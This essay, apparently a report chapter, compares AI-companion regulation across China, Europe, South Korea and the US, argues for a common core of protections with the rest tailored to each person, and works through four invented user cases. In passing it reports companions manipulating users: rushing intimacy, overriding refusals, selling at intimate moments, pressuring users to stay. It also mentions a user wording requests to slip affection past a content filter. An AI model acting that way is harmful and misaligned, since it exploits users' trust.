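Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, attributes the differences to two philosophies. In Xin's account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool, leaves the relationship to the user's choice, and intervenes only to prevent extremes such as suicide, while China sees the user as vulnerable and the relationship as part of society. The table partly supports this, since only China has rules on virtual relatives, dependence and leaving. But California's break reminders for minors go beyond preventing suicide. Xin's analysis is also based on the December draft of the Measures, and the final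 version allows more individual choice by letting older adults talk to virtual relatives.

One product could, for the most part, satisfy all these laws. It would tell users it is an AI at the start and every three hours, remind everyone of the time after two hours, refuse romance with minors, and respond to a crisis with both a helpline and a call. But companies have little reason to build it. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft did not cover products for users abroad, and the final Measures also apply only to services for the public in China. MiniMax can therefore run Xingye under the Chinese norms and its foreign counterpart, Talkie, under looser ones.

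A company that wanted a single standard would still face some differences between countries' laws. China's article 8 bans verbal abuse that damages users' dignity and mental health, with no exception for fiction, so it could rule out characters like the school bully on Zeta. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no such ban. A company could drop such characters everywhere, but Korean users would lose stories they enjoy.

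The hardest conflict concerns personal data. To follow the Chinese rules, a company has to know its users' ages, keep their emergency contacts and watch their conversations for signs of dependence or despair. This monitoring would often reveal information about a person's mental health, which European data protection law allows companies to process only on narrow grounds, such as explicit consent. If a user refused that consent, the company could no longer look for the signs that the Chinese rules require it to act on.

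## Should the same norms hold for every population?

A single AI companion could comply with nearly all of the laws in force in China, Europe, South Korea and the United States. But those laws don't settle whether it should behave the same way towards all its users, because most of what a companion says is legal everywhere. For example, none of these laws stops an AI boyfriend from calling a woman "baby" in its second message.

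Norms could be the same for everybody, they could differ by country, or everyone could get a few fixed protections while the rest depends on the person. The third option has the best support, mainly because people in the same country want such different things.

### Relational norms

People judge the same act differently depending on the relationship. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, give the example of a chatbot that tells a lonely, depressed user to change the subject. That is reasonable from a maths tutor but looks like a fault in a wellness app. Their theory sorts what relationships do for people into four functions:

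- Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything back.
- Transaction means trading benefits and keeping count.
- Hierarchy means that one person leads and the other follows, to the advantage of both.
- Mating covers romance, sex and having children together.

A relational norm is an expectation about whether a relationship should serve one of these functions, and how strongly. Most people expect a great deal of care from a spouse and dislike a spouse who keeps count of favours. They expect a boss to give orders and pay wages, and not to flirt. In an American sample, such expectations predicted people's moral judgements better than family relatedness or social closeness did. The theory also helps to explain why Soul's sales prompts annoyed its users. Soul offered women a relationship of care and romance, and the prompts interrupted it with a transaction.

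Earp and colleagues suppose that every society needs all four functions, but that societies differ in what counts as fulfilling them, which relationships should serve them, and how strictly. Neighbours in a Chinese farming village may look after one another without keeping track of favours, while those in a city apartment block may owe each other very little. Every society has rules about who may flirt with whom, but a remark that counts as flirting in one may be small talk in another.

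The theory describes the norms people hold but doesn't evaluate them, so it can't settle which norms companions should follow. There is also little evidence on how far people apply these norms to AI. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults what they expected in seven types of relationship. A survey of one country can't test the claim about differences between societies.

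### One set of norms for everyone

The argument for universal norms has three premises:

1. Everyone has an interest in not being deceived or manipulated.
2. Companions harm people in the same way everywhere.
3. Apps cross borders, so protections that stop at a border are unfair or useless.

One objection to the first premise is that many people enjoy a companion that never breaks character, and nobody wrongs them by supplying the illusion they asked for. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues) answers this with a test from medical ethics, under which consent counts only if a person is capable of deciding, chooses freely and knows the relevant facts. An adult who sets up a love story with an AI passes this test, but a woman who believes an AI boyfriend's claim that she is his only girlfriend does not, because she doesn't know the claim is false. The same sentence can therefore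 entertain one person and deceive another, but both have the same interest in not being deceived.

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Anthis and colleagues showed people in Britain, the United States, India and Nigeria chatbots that behaved like companions, and found no significant difference between the countries in their reactions. The drop in ratings tended to be larger among women, older people and those who seldom used AI. However, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that designing a chatbot to seem more human made Brazilians more inclined to use it again, see it as a friend and trust it, but made Japanese participants less inclined to do each of these.

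Neither experiment measured harm, and nobody yet knows whether companions affect loneliness differently in East Asia and the West. A defender of universal norms can reply that some protections are worth having even where the danger is smaller. If Japanese users are harder to manipulate, they still lose nothing when companions are barred from begging them to stay. But this reply works only for norms that take little away from users. A universal ban on cruel characters would take away stories that many Koreans enjoy, so its defenders would have to show that the characters do harm.

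Companies can run separate versions for different countries, as MiniMax does with Xingye and Talkie, so separate norms are practical, but that doesn't show they are fair. If a companion in Shanghai may not emotionally manipulate its user for money, it is hard to see why one in Chicago should be allowed to. Fairness is a reason to protect users in both countries from deception and pressure, but not to require companions to flirt at the same pace.

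### Norms by country

Defenders of national norms argue that people in different countries expect different things of courtship, family and plain speaking. They add that people's alternatives to AI companions also differ, because a cheap therapist, a sister nearby or a realistic chance of marrying is easier to find in some places than in others. If a good norm has to fit people's expectations, alternatives and laws, it seems natural to set norms country by country.

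Their best evidence comes from Soul. Lai and Cheon attribute the women's dislike of instant endearments to *hanxu*, an implicit reserve under which two people earn intimacy gradually and often without words. One woman said, "I thought we would slowly get closer", but the AI boyfriend called her "baby" at once. When another tried to slow him down, he asked why her husband couldn't express intimacy. In her diary, Lai described refusing a kiss and telling him that his standard was not hers. He first said he had been joking, then offered to take things slowly because she was "conservative" about physical contact. She briefly felt comforted, then resented having an AI assess her character.

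Lai and Cheon contrast this with earlier research on Replika, whose users treated "I love you" as a milestone. The contrast is as much between products as between cultures, since a declaration of love can't be a milestone if it arrives in the first few messages. All 16 interviewees used the same Chinese app, so the study can't show that Americans would have reacted differently. Many American women would also object to a stranger who called himself their husband and ignored their refusals. Not all the interviewees wanted more reserve. One worked out phrases such as "husband, hug me" to get affection past the content filter.

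A bigger difficulty for national norms is that a Chinese company wrote Soul's AI boyfriend for Chinese users, and his manner still didn't suit the women who had to talk to him.

Evidence on non-romantic uses of AI suggests that what people want from AI differs a good deal between China and the United States. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), 116 Chinese people, 127 European Americans and 105 African Americans each read about one imagined AI system and chose between pairs of descriptions of its ideal version. The shares below are calculated from the average answers to each choice.

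| The ideal AI... | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The imagined systems managed homes, health, teamwork, lessons, wildlife or factories. None was a companion, and someone who wants a warm home system may not want an AI boyfriend. The Chinese group was almost nine years younger on average than the European American one, and 70 percent male. These differences could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

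Even if Chinese users want an AI with feelings more than Americans do, it doesn't follow that companions in China should claim to have them. A company can't satisfy that wish by programming an AI to say it has feelings. A stronger wish may also make a false claim more likely to win users' trust, which would be a reason for companions there to be more candid.

National norms are also open to a moral objection, because a country's expectations can be unjust. If many people in a country think that wives should obey their husbands, that doesn't entitle an AI husband to give orders. Defenders of national norms can reply that a country's own government and companies are better judges of its customs than a firm in San Francisco, and that no manner is neutral. Korean and Japanese verb endings mark politeness, for example, so a persona has to choose a level of politeness in its first sentence. This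 is a good argument for setting a persona's opening manner locally, but it doesn't justify keeping that manner after a user objects to it.

### A common core, with the rest left to the person

The argument for the compromise also has three premises:

1. Some protections are worth having whatever kind of relationship a user wants.
2. Beyond those protections, what suits people depends more on their age, situation and wishes than on their country.
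3. A companion can learn enough about these things to adapt without doing more harm than good.

Manzini and colleagues, who mostly worked at Google, take this approach to AI assistants. They look for a minimal set of requirements and leave each person to decide what relationship with an AI, if any, they want beyond it. Their requirements rest on four values: benefit, human flourishing (growing into the kind of person one wants to be), autonomy and care. Applied to companions, and combined with Lai and Cheon's proposals and some existing laws, the approach might look like this:

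| | The same for everyone | Adjusted to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | No lies about exclusivity, no selling at intimate or painful moments | Whether there is any (never with a minor), its pace, forms of address |
| Disclosure | Never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks | How often reminders appear, and in what form |
| Dependence | No pressure to stay, to pay or to give up other people | When to raise the subject, what limits to offer |
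| Ending | Let the user leave at once, give fair notice of a closure and hand over the records | How to say goodbye, what else to preserve |

Manzini and colleagues admit that their values come from Western ethics and are unlikely to represent other cultures well. Someone who thinks that families should make important decisions together may give autonomy less weight. But people can agree on a rule for different reasons. Chinese regulators, who emphasize social order more than individual choice, have also required disclosure and banned emotional manipulation. Earp and colleagues add that a Confucian might urge caution about relationships with AI because it has no genuine feeling to offer. This reason also supports the view that a companion shouldn't pretend to have feelings.

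The seven-country survey covered only Western countries, so the small share of variation it found by country does little to support the second premise, and therefore the compromise, worldwide. In the study by Ge and colleagues, cultural group accounted for 17 percent of the variation in how much people valued connection with an AI and 5 percent of the variation in how much they valued control over it. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Western ones, but adding China to the survey could well raise the share due to country.

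Larger national differences would not defeat it, however. Even at 17 percent, most of the variation is between people in the same group, and a companion can ask people what they want. A simple way to combine what it knows about a country with what it learns from a person is:

estimate = w · (the person's own answers) + (1 − w) · (the national average)

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of times the person has shown what they want, and k is how unreliable each sign is compared with the real differences between people in that country. If k is 1, the first sign counts for half of the estimate, and after nine signs the national average counts for a tenth. A companion in China could sensibly start with some reserve, but still relying on that assumption a month later would mean ignoring what the user had shown.

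The third premise is the weakest. Companies already keep people talking by adapting to their wishes, and a company that learns how lonely someone is can use this to sell to them. A dependent user may also want more of whatever feeds the dependence. Lai and Cheon concede that a better-paced AI romance could be more convincing and so harder to give up.

Their remedy is to give users control over the companion's behaviour. A user could choose how it addresses her, which topics it avoids and how often it writes first, and could return it to a neutral tone with a single tap. Earp and colleagues suggest that competent users could also authorise an AI in advance to overrule them. For example, a user could decide on Sunday that the companion must say goodnight by midnight on weekdays, and it would do so on Thursday even if she wanted to keep talking. But most Americans who use AI for company haven't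 customised it, so the default settings would determine how it treats many users. Regulators would have to examine the defaults as well as the available settings.

The four people in the cases below are invented, though each resembles users in the research.

### A woman in Chengdu with an AI boyfriend

Suppose a 26-year-old woman has talked to the same AI boyfriend most nights for two years. She is an adult and wants a romance, so it is acceptable for him to be her boyfriend. *Hanxu* is by now a poor guide to how he should speak to her, since she may like being called his wife. But if he is also the boyfriend of thousands of other women, he can't tell her that she is the only one. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) lists one AI character with many human partners among the forms of AI romance. Some people accept that arrangement, but they can't accept it without knowing about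 it.

She knows that he is an AI. A pop-up reminding her of this while she is talking about her mother's illness would hurt her and teach her nothing. Lai and Cheon recommend that reminders come at natural pauses, explain why they have appeared and avoid treating the user as sick. It would help her more if he were honest about what he remembers. If he has lost what she told him last week, he should admit it and ask, instead of making something up.

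Two years of nightly conversation don't prove emotional dependence, but if she can't cut down and has stopped seeing people, he should raise the subject and offer limits she can set herself. He should not turn cold to drive her away, because withdrawing affection is also a form of pressure. Advice to talk to her friends may not be enough either. *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) mentions a user who said that other people called her melodramatic when she complained, and that only the AI listened.

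If she wants to leave him, perhaps for a human boyfriend, he should not plead or act jealous. If the company closes the service, it should give her months to prepare, her records, and a last conversation that doesn't advertise a replacement. Earp and colleagues compare an AI provider with parents who employ a nanny. Parents who have to let the nanny go will prepare their child because they love the child. A company has no such motive, so a rule has to require it to prepare its users. That rule should set a minimum notice period, which Chinese law does not.

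### A Korean teenager writing a romance

A 16-year-old in Busan is writing a love story with an AI, which plays the boy. A single romance norm for every user would either stop her from writing it or let an AI court her. An age-based norm can allow the AI to write a romance between characters her age, without sexual content, but not to court her in its own voice.

The distinction blurs if a teenager gives the heroine her own name and problems. One test is how the AI responds when she steps out of the story. If she asks whether the boy in the story really loves her, the AI should drop the role and tell her that it is an AI and that the love belongs to the character. If she keeps asking, or starts telling the boy about her own day, it should move the story into the third person. This will spoil the fun for some teenagers who fully understand what they are doing. Being stricter with teenagers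 than with adults is still reasonable, because children are more likely than adults to see robots as real social partners, according to studies that Earp and colleagues cite. Those studies are weaker evidence about a 16-year-old using an AI companion on a phone.

For a user writing a story with the app, a label that stays on the screen is enough disclosure. To avoid encouraging dependence, the app could end late-evening scenes at a natural break instead of a cliffhanger that would keep her up. A daily limit would be cruder because it would treat an hour of writing the same as an hour of being courted by the companion.

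This is the easiest of the four relationships to end, because stories have endings. The AI should help her write a last chapter if she wants one, and should not invent a crisis each time she tries to finish. She should also be able to take the text with her, even if an age check shuts her out, because losing a year of her own writing would be a separate harm from losing a character, which may also upset her.

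### A Japanese widower who wants his wife's voice

A 78-year-old man in Osaka lives alone and sees almost nobody. He has hours of recordings of his late wife and wants an AI companion that speaks in her voice.

The dead woman whose voice the companion imitates has interests too, or had them. If she said before her death that she didn't want this, her wish should decide the matter. If she never mentioned it, his need seems to outweigh a wish that nobody knows she had. The companion could then read her letters aloud and talk to him about the weather in her voice. It should not claim to be her, invent memories, or tell him that she forgives him for something. He may be able to live with never knowing whether she forgave him, and a made-up answer could displace what he remembers of her. The companion can be affectionate, but it should make clear that any new declaration of love is its own and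 not hers.

Disclosure matters most in this case, because her voice contradicts whatever label is on the screen. The companion should introduce itself aloud, in a different voice, at the start of each conversation. If he develops dementia, it should not keep telling him that his wife is dead, because he might grieve again each time. It can say instead that it is the talking program his daughter set up. Manzini and colleagues' test of consent requires the capacity to decide, so while he still has that capacity, he should choose what happens if he becomes confused. For example, he could have the program stop using her voice and call his daughter.

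He will probably come to rely on the companion, and he has few people to turn to. No one knows whether companions help people as isolated as he is. The companion should make it easier for him to see others, for instance by reminding him of a neighbourhood lunch and offering to ring and say he is coming. Limiting how often he can hear her voice to push him out of the house would be cruel and might not work.

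If the service closed, he would be bereaved a second time. Earp and colleagues point out that people can increasingly run capable models on their own computers, where no provider can change or withdraw them. A company that sells a dead person's voice should have to supply a version that customers can run themselves, or pay someone else to keep the service going. If he decides to stop, the company should let him keep the original recordings and never use her voice to ask him to come back.

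### A married American who confides in an assistant

*Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that most of its participants first used a general assistant for work or creative projects and developed romantic feelings for it later. Some regarded the AI as an addition to a human partnership rather than a replacement for one.

If a married man complains about his wife but hasn't asked for a romance, the assistant should not start one or answer him with endearments. If he does ask, the assistant may agree, since he is an adult and no law forbids it, though a company may decide that its assistant doesn't do romance. His wife's interests matter too, and the assistant can't know what the couple have agreed. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) were unsure whether loyalty and exclusivity applied to AI partners, and whether it was ethical to have a human partner as well. The assistant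 shouldn't declare whether an AI romance is cheating, but it can tell him that couples disagree about this and ask what his wife would think.

Reminding him that it is an AI would achieve little. It would help him more to know that it has heard only his side of the marriage, and that the company may keep what he says. Privacy can be part of an AI's appeal. A man whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed preferred confiding in his AI companion because his girlfriend had told a friend something about him that then spread among all his friends. An AI won't gossip with a user's friends, but the company that runs it can leak or use what he tells it.

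For this man, telling the assistant things he used to tell his wife would be a warning sign of dependence. The assistant can help him work out how to say them to her. It shouldn't refuse to listen, because rehearsing may make some of them easier to tell her, and because in some marriages it isn't safe to speak freely.

He may not think of the arrangement as a relationship that could end. But the company can change the assistant's manner overnight, and he might lose a confidant he hadn't known he relied on. The company should announce such changes in advance and let him keep the old manner for a while, unless it was harmful. When he wants to stop for the evening, the assistant need only say goodnight.

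### Nationality as a first guess

Changing the details of the four cases suggests that personal circumstances matter more than country. If the widower lived in Ohio and the married man in Osaka, the advice about the voice, the wife's wishes and the confidences would stay nearly the same. The companion's initial manner, the legal duties and perhaps the way the companion spoke of the dead would change. But if the Korean writer were 30, the limits on her romance would largely disappear. If the woman in Chengdu had begun to cancel plans with friends, her companion should behave differently that same week. Readers who would have answered the four cases differently may reach another conclusion, but they would need to identify something about the country that mattered more than age or bereavement.

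Writing about culture and AI often relies too heavily on nationality to predict what people will like. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) rightly warns that an emotional AI built for Westerners can seem wrong or even offensive elsewhere, and recommends adapting systems to regions. It describes communication in Japan and Korea as often formal, hierarchical and indirect. That description would not have led anyone to create the rude school bully who became the most popular character on Zeta. Similarly, a designer who had read about Japanese funerals for robots might have expected Japanese people to warm to a more humanlike chatbot, but the Japanese participants in the experiment felt less warmly towards it.

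Even real differences between group averages are poor guides to individuals. In the study by Ge and colleagues, Chinese participants rated the importance of connecting with an AI 1.2 points higher than European Americans did on a five-point scale, which is a large gap. But ratings varied so much within each group that a randomly chosen European American would value connection more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about one time in five. African Americans rated it 0.53 points higher than European Americans did, a gap almost half as large within a single country. Ge and colleagues warn against treating cultural groups as uniform.

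A wrong guess does little harm if the user can correct it in one message, but much more if a company builds it into a fixed persona, as Soul did, or a government writes it into law. Migrants would do worst under fixed national norms, because the companion would have to treat a Chinese student in Chicago as either a typical American or a typical Chinese woman, and she may be neither.

### When the state wants more births

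The governments of China, Japan and South Korea all want more births, and an official might see an AI boyfriend as a rival to a husband. If the woman in Chengdu wants children and spends every evening with her AI boyfriend, encouraging her to meet people could serve both her and the government. Their interests conflict if she doesn't want to marry, or would marry only on terms that no man has offered her.

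A government can fairly point out that low birth rates affect other people, since fewer workers will have to support more pensioners. That can justify paying for childcare or helping newlyweds with housing. These policies give a woman who uses an AI companion another option and leave the decision to her. Shutting down the companion takes an option away, and the government should have to show a benefit large enough to justify the loss. Programming the companion to talk her into marriage would be worse, because it would use her trust for a purpose she doesn't know about. That would be manipulation, just as it would be if a company did it to increase revenue.

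A companion should not judge what is good for its user by the state's view of births, because that view can reverse, as it has in China. For decades the government punished couples for having too many children. A companion that served population policy would have discouraged a woman from having a second child in 1990, but would urge a woman in the same position to have one in 2026. The change in policy alone would not have reversed women's interests.

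The gain in births could also be very small. China has nearly 8 million births a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a million women lost an AI boyfriend and each became one percentage point more likely to have a baby in a given year. That would add 10,000 births, or a little over 0.1 percent. No study has shown even that large an effect, and some of the women would find another app.

A companion can still talk honestly about children. If its user asks how fertility changes with age, it should tell her, even if the answer leads her to spend less time with the companion. It should believe her if she says she doesn't want a family, and if she says she does, it should take that as seriously as any other plan and help her with it.
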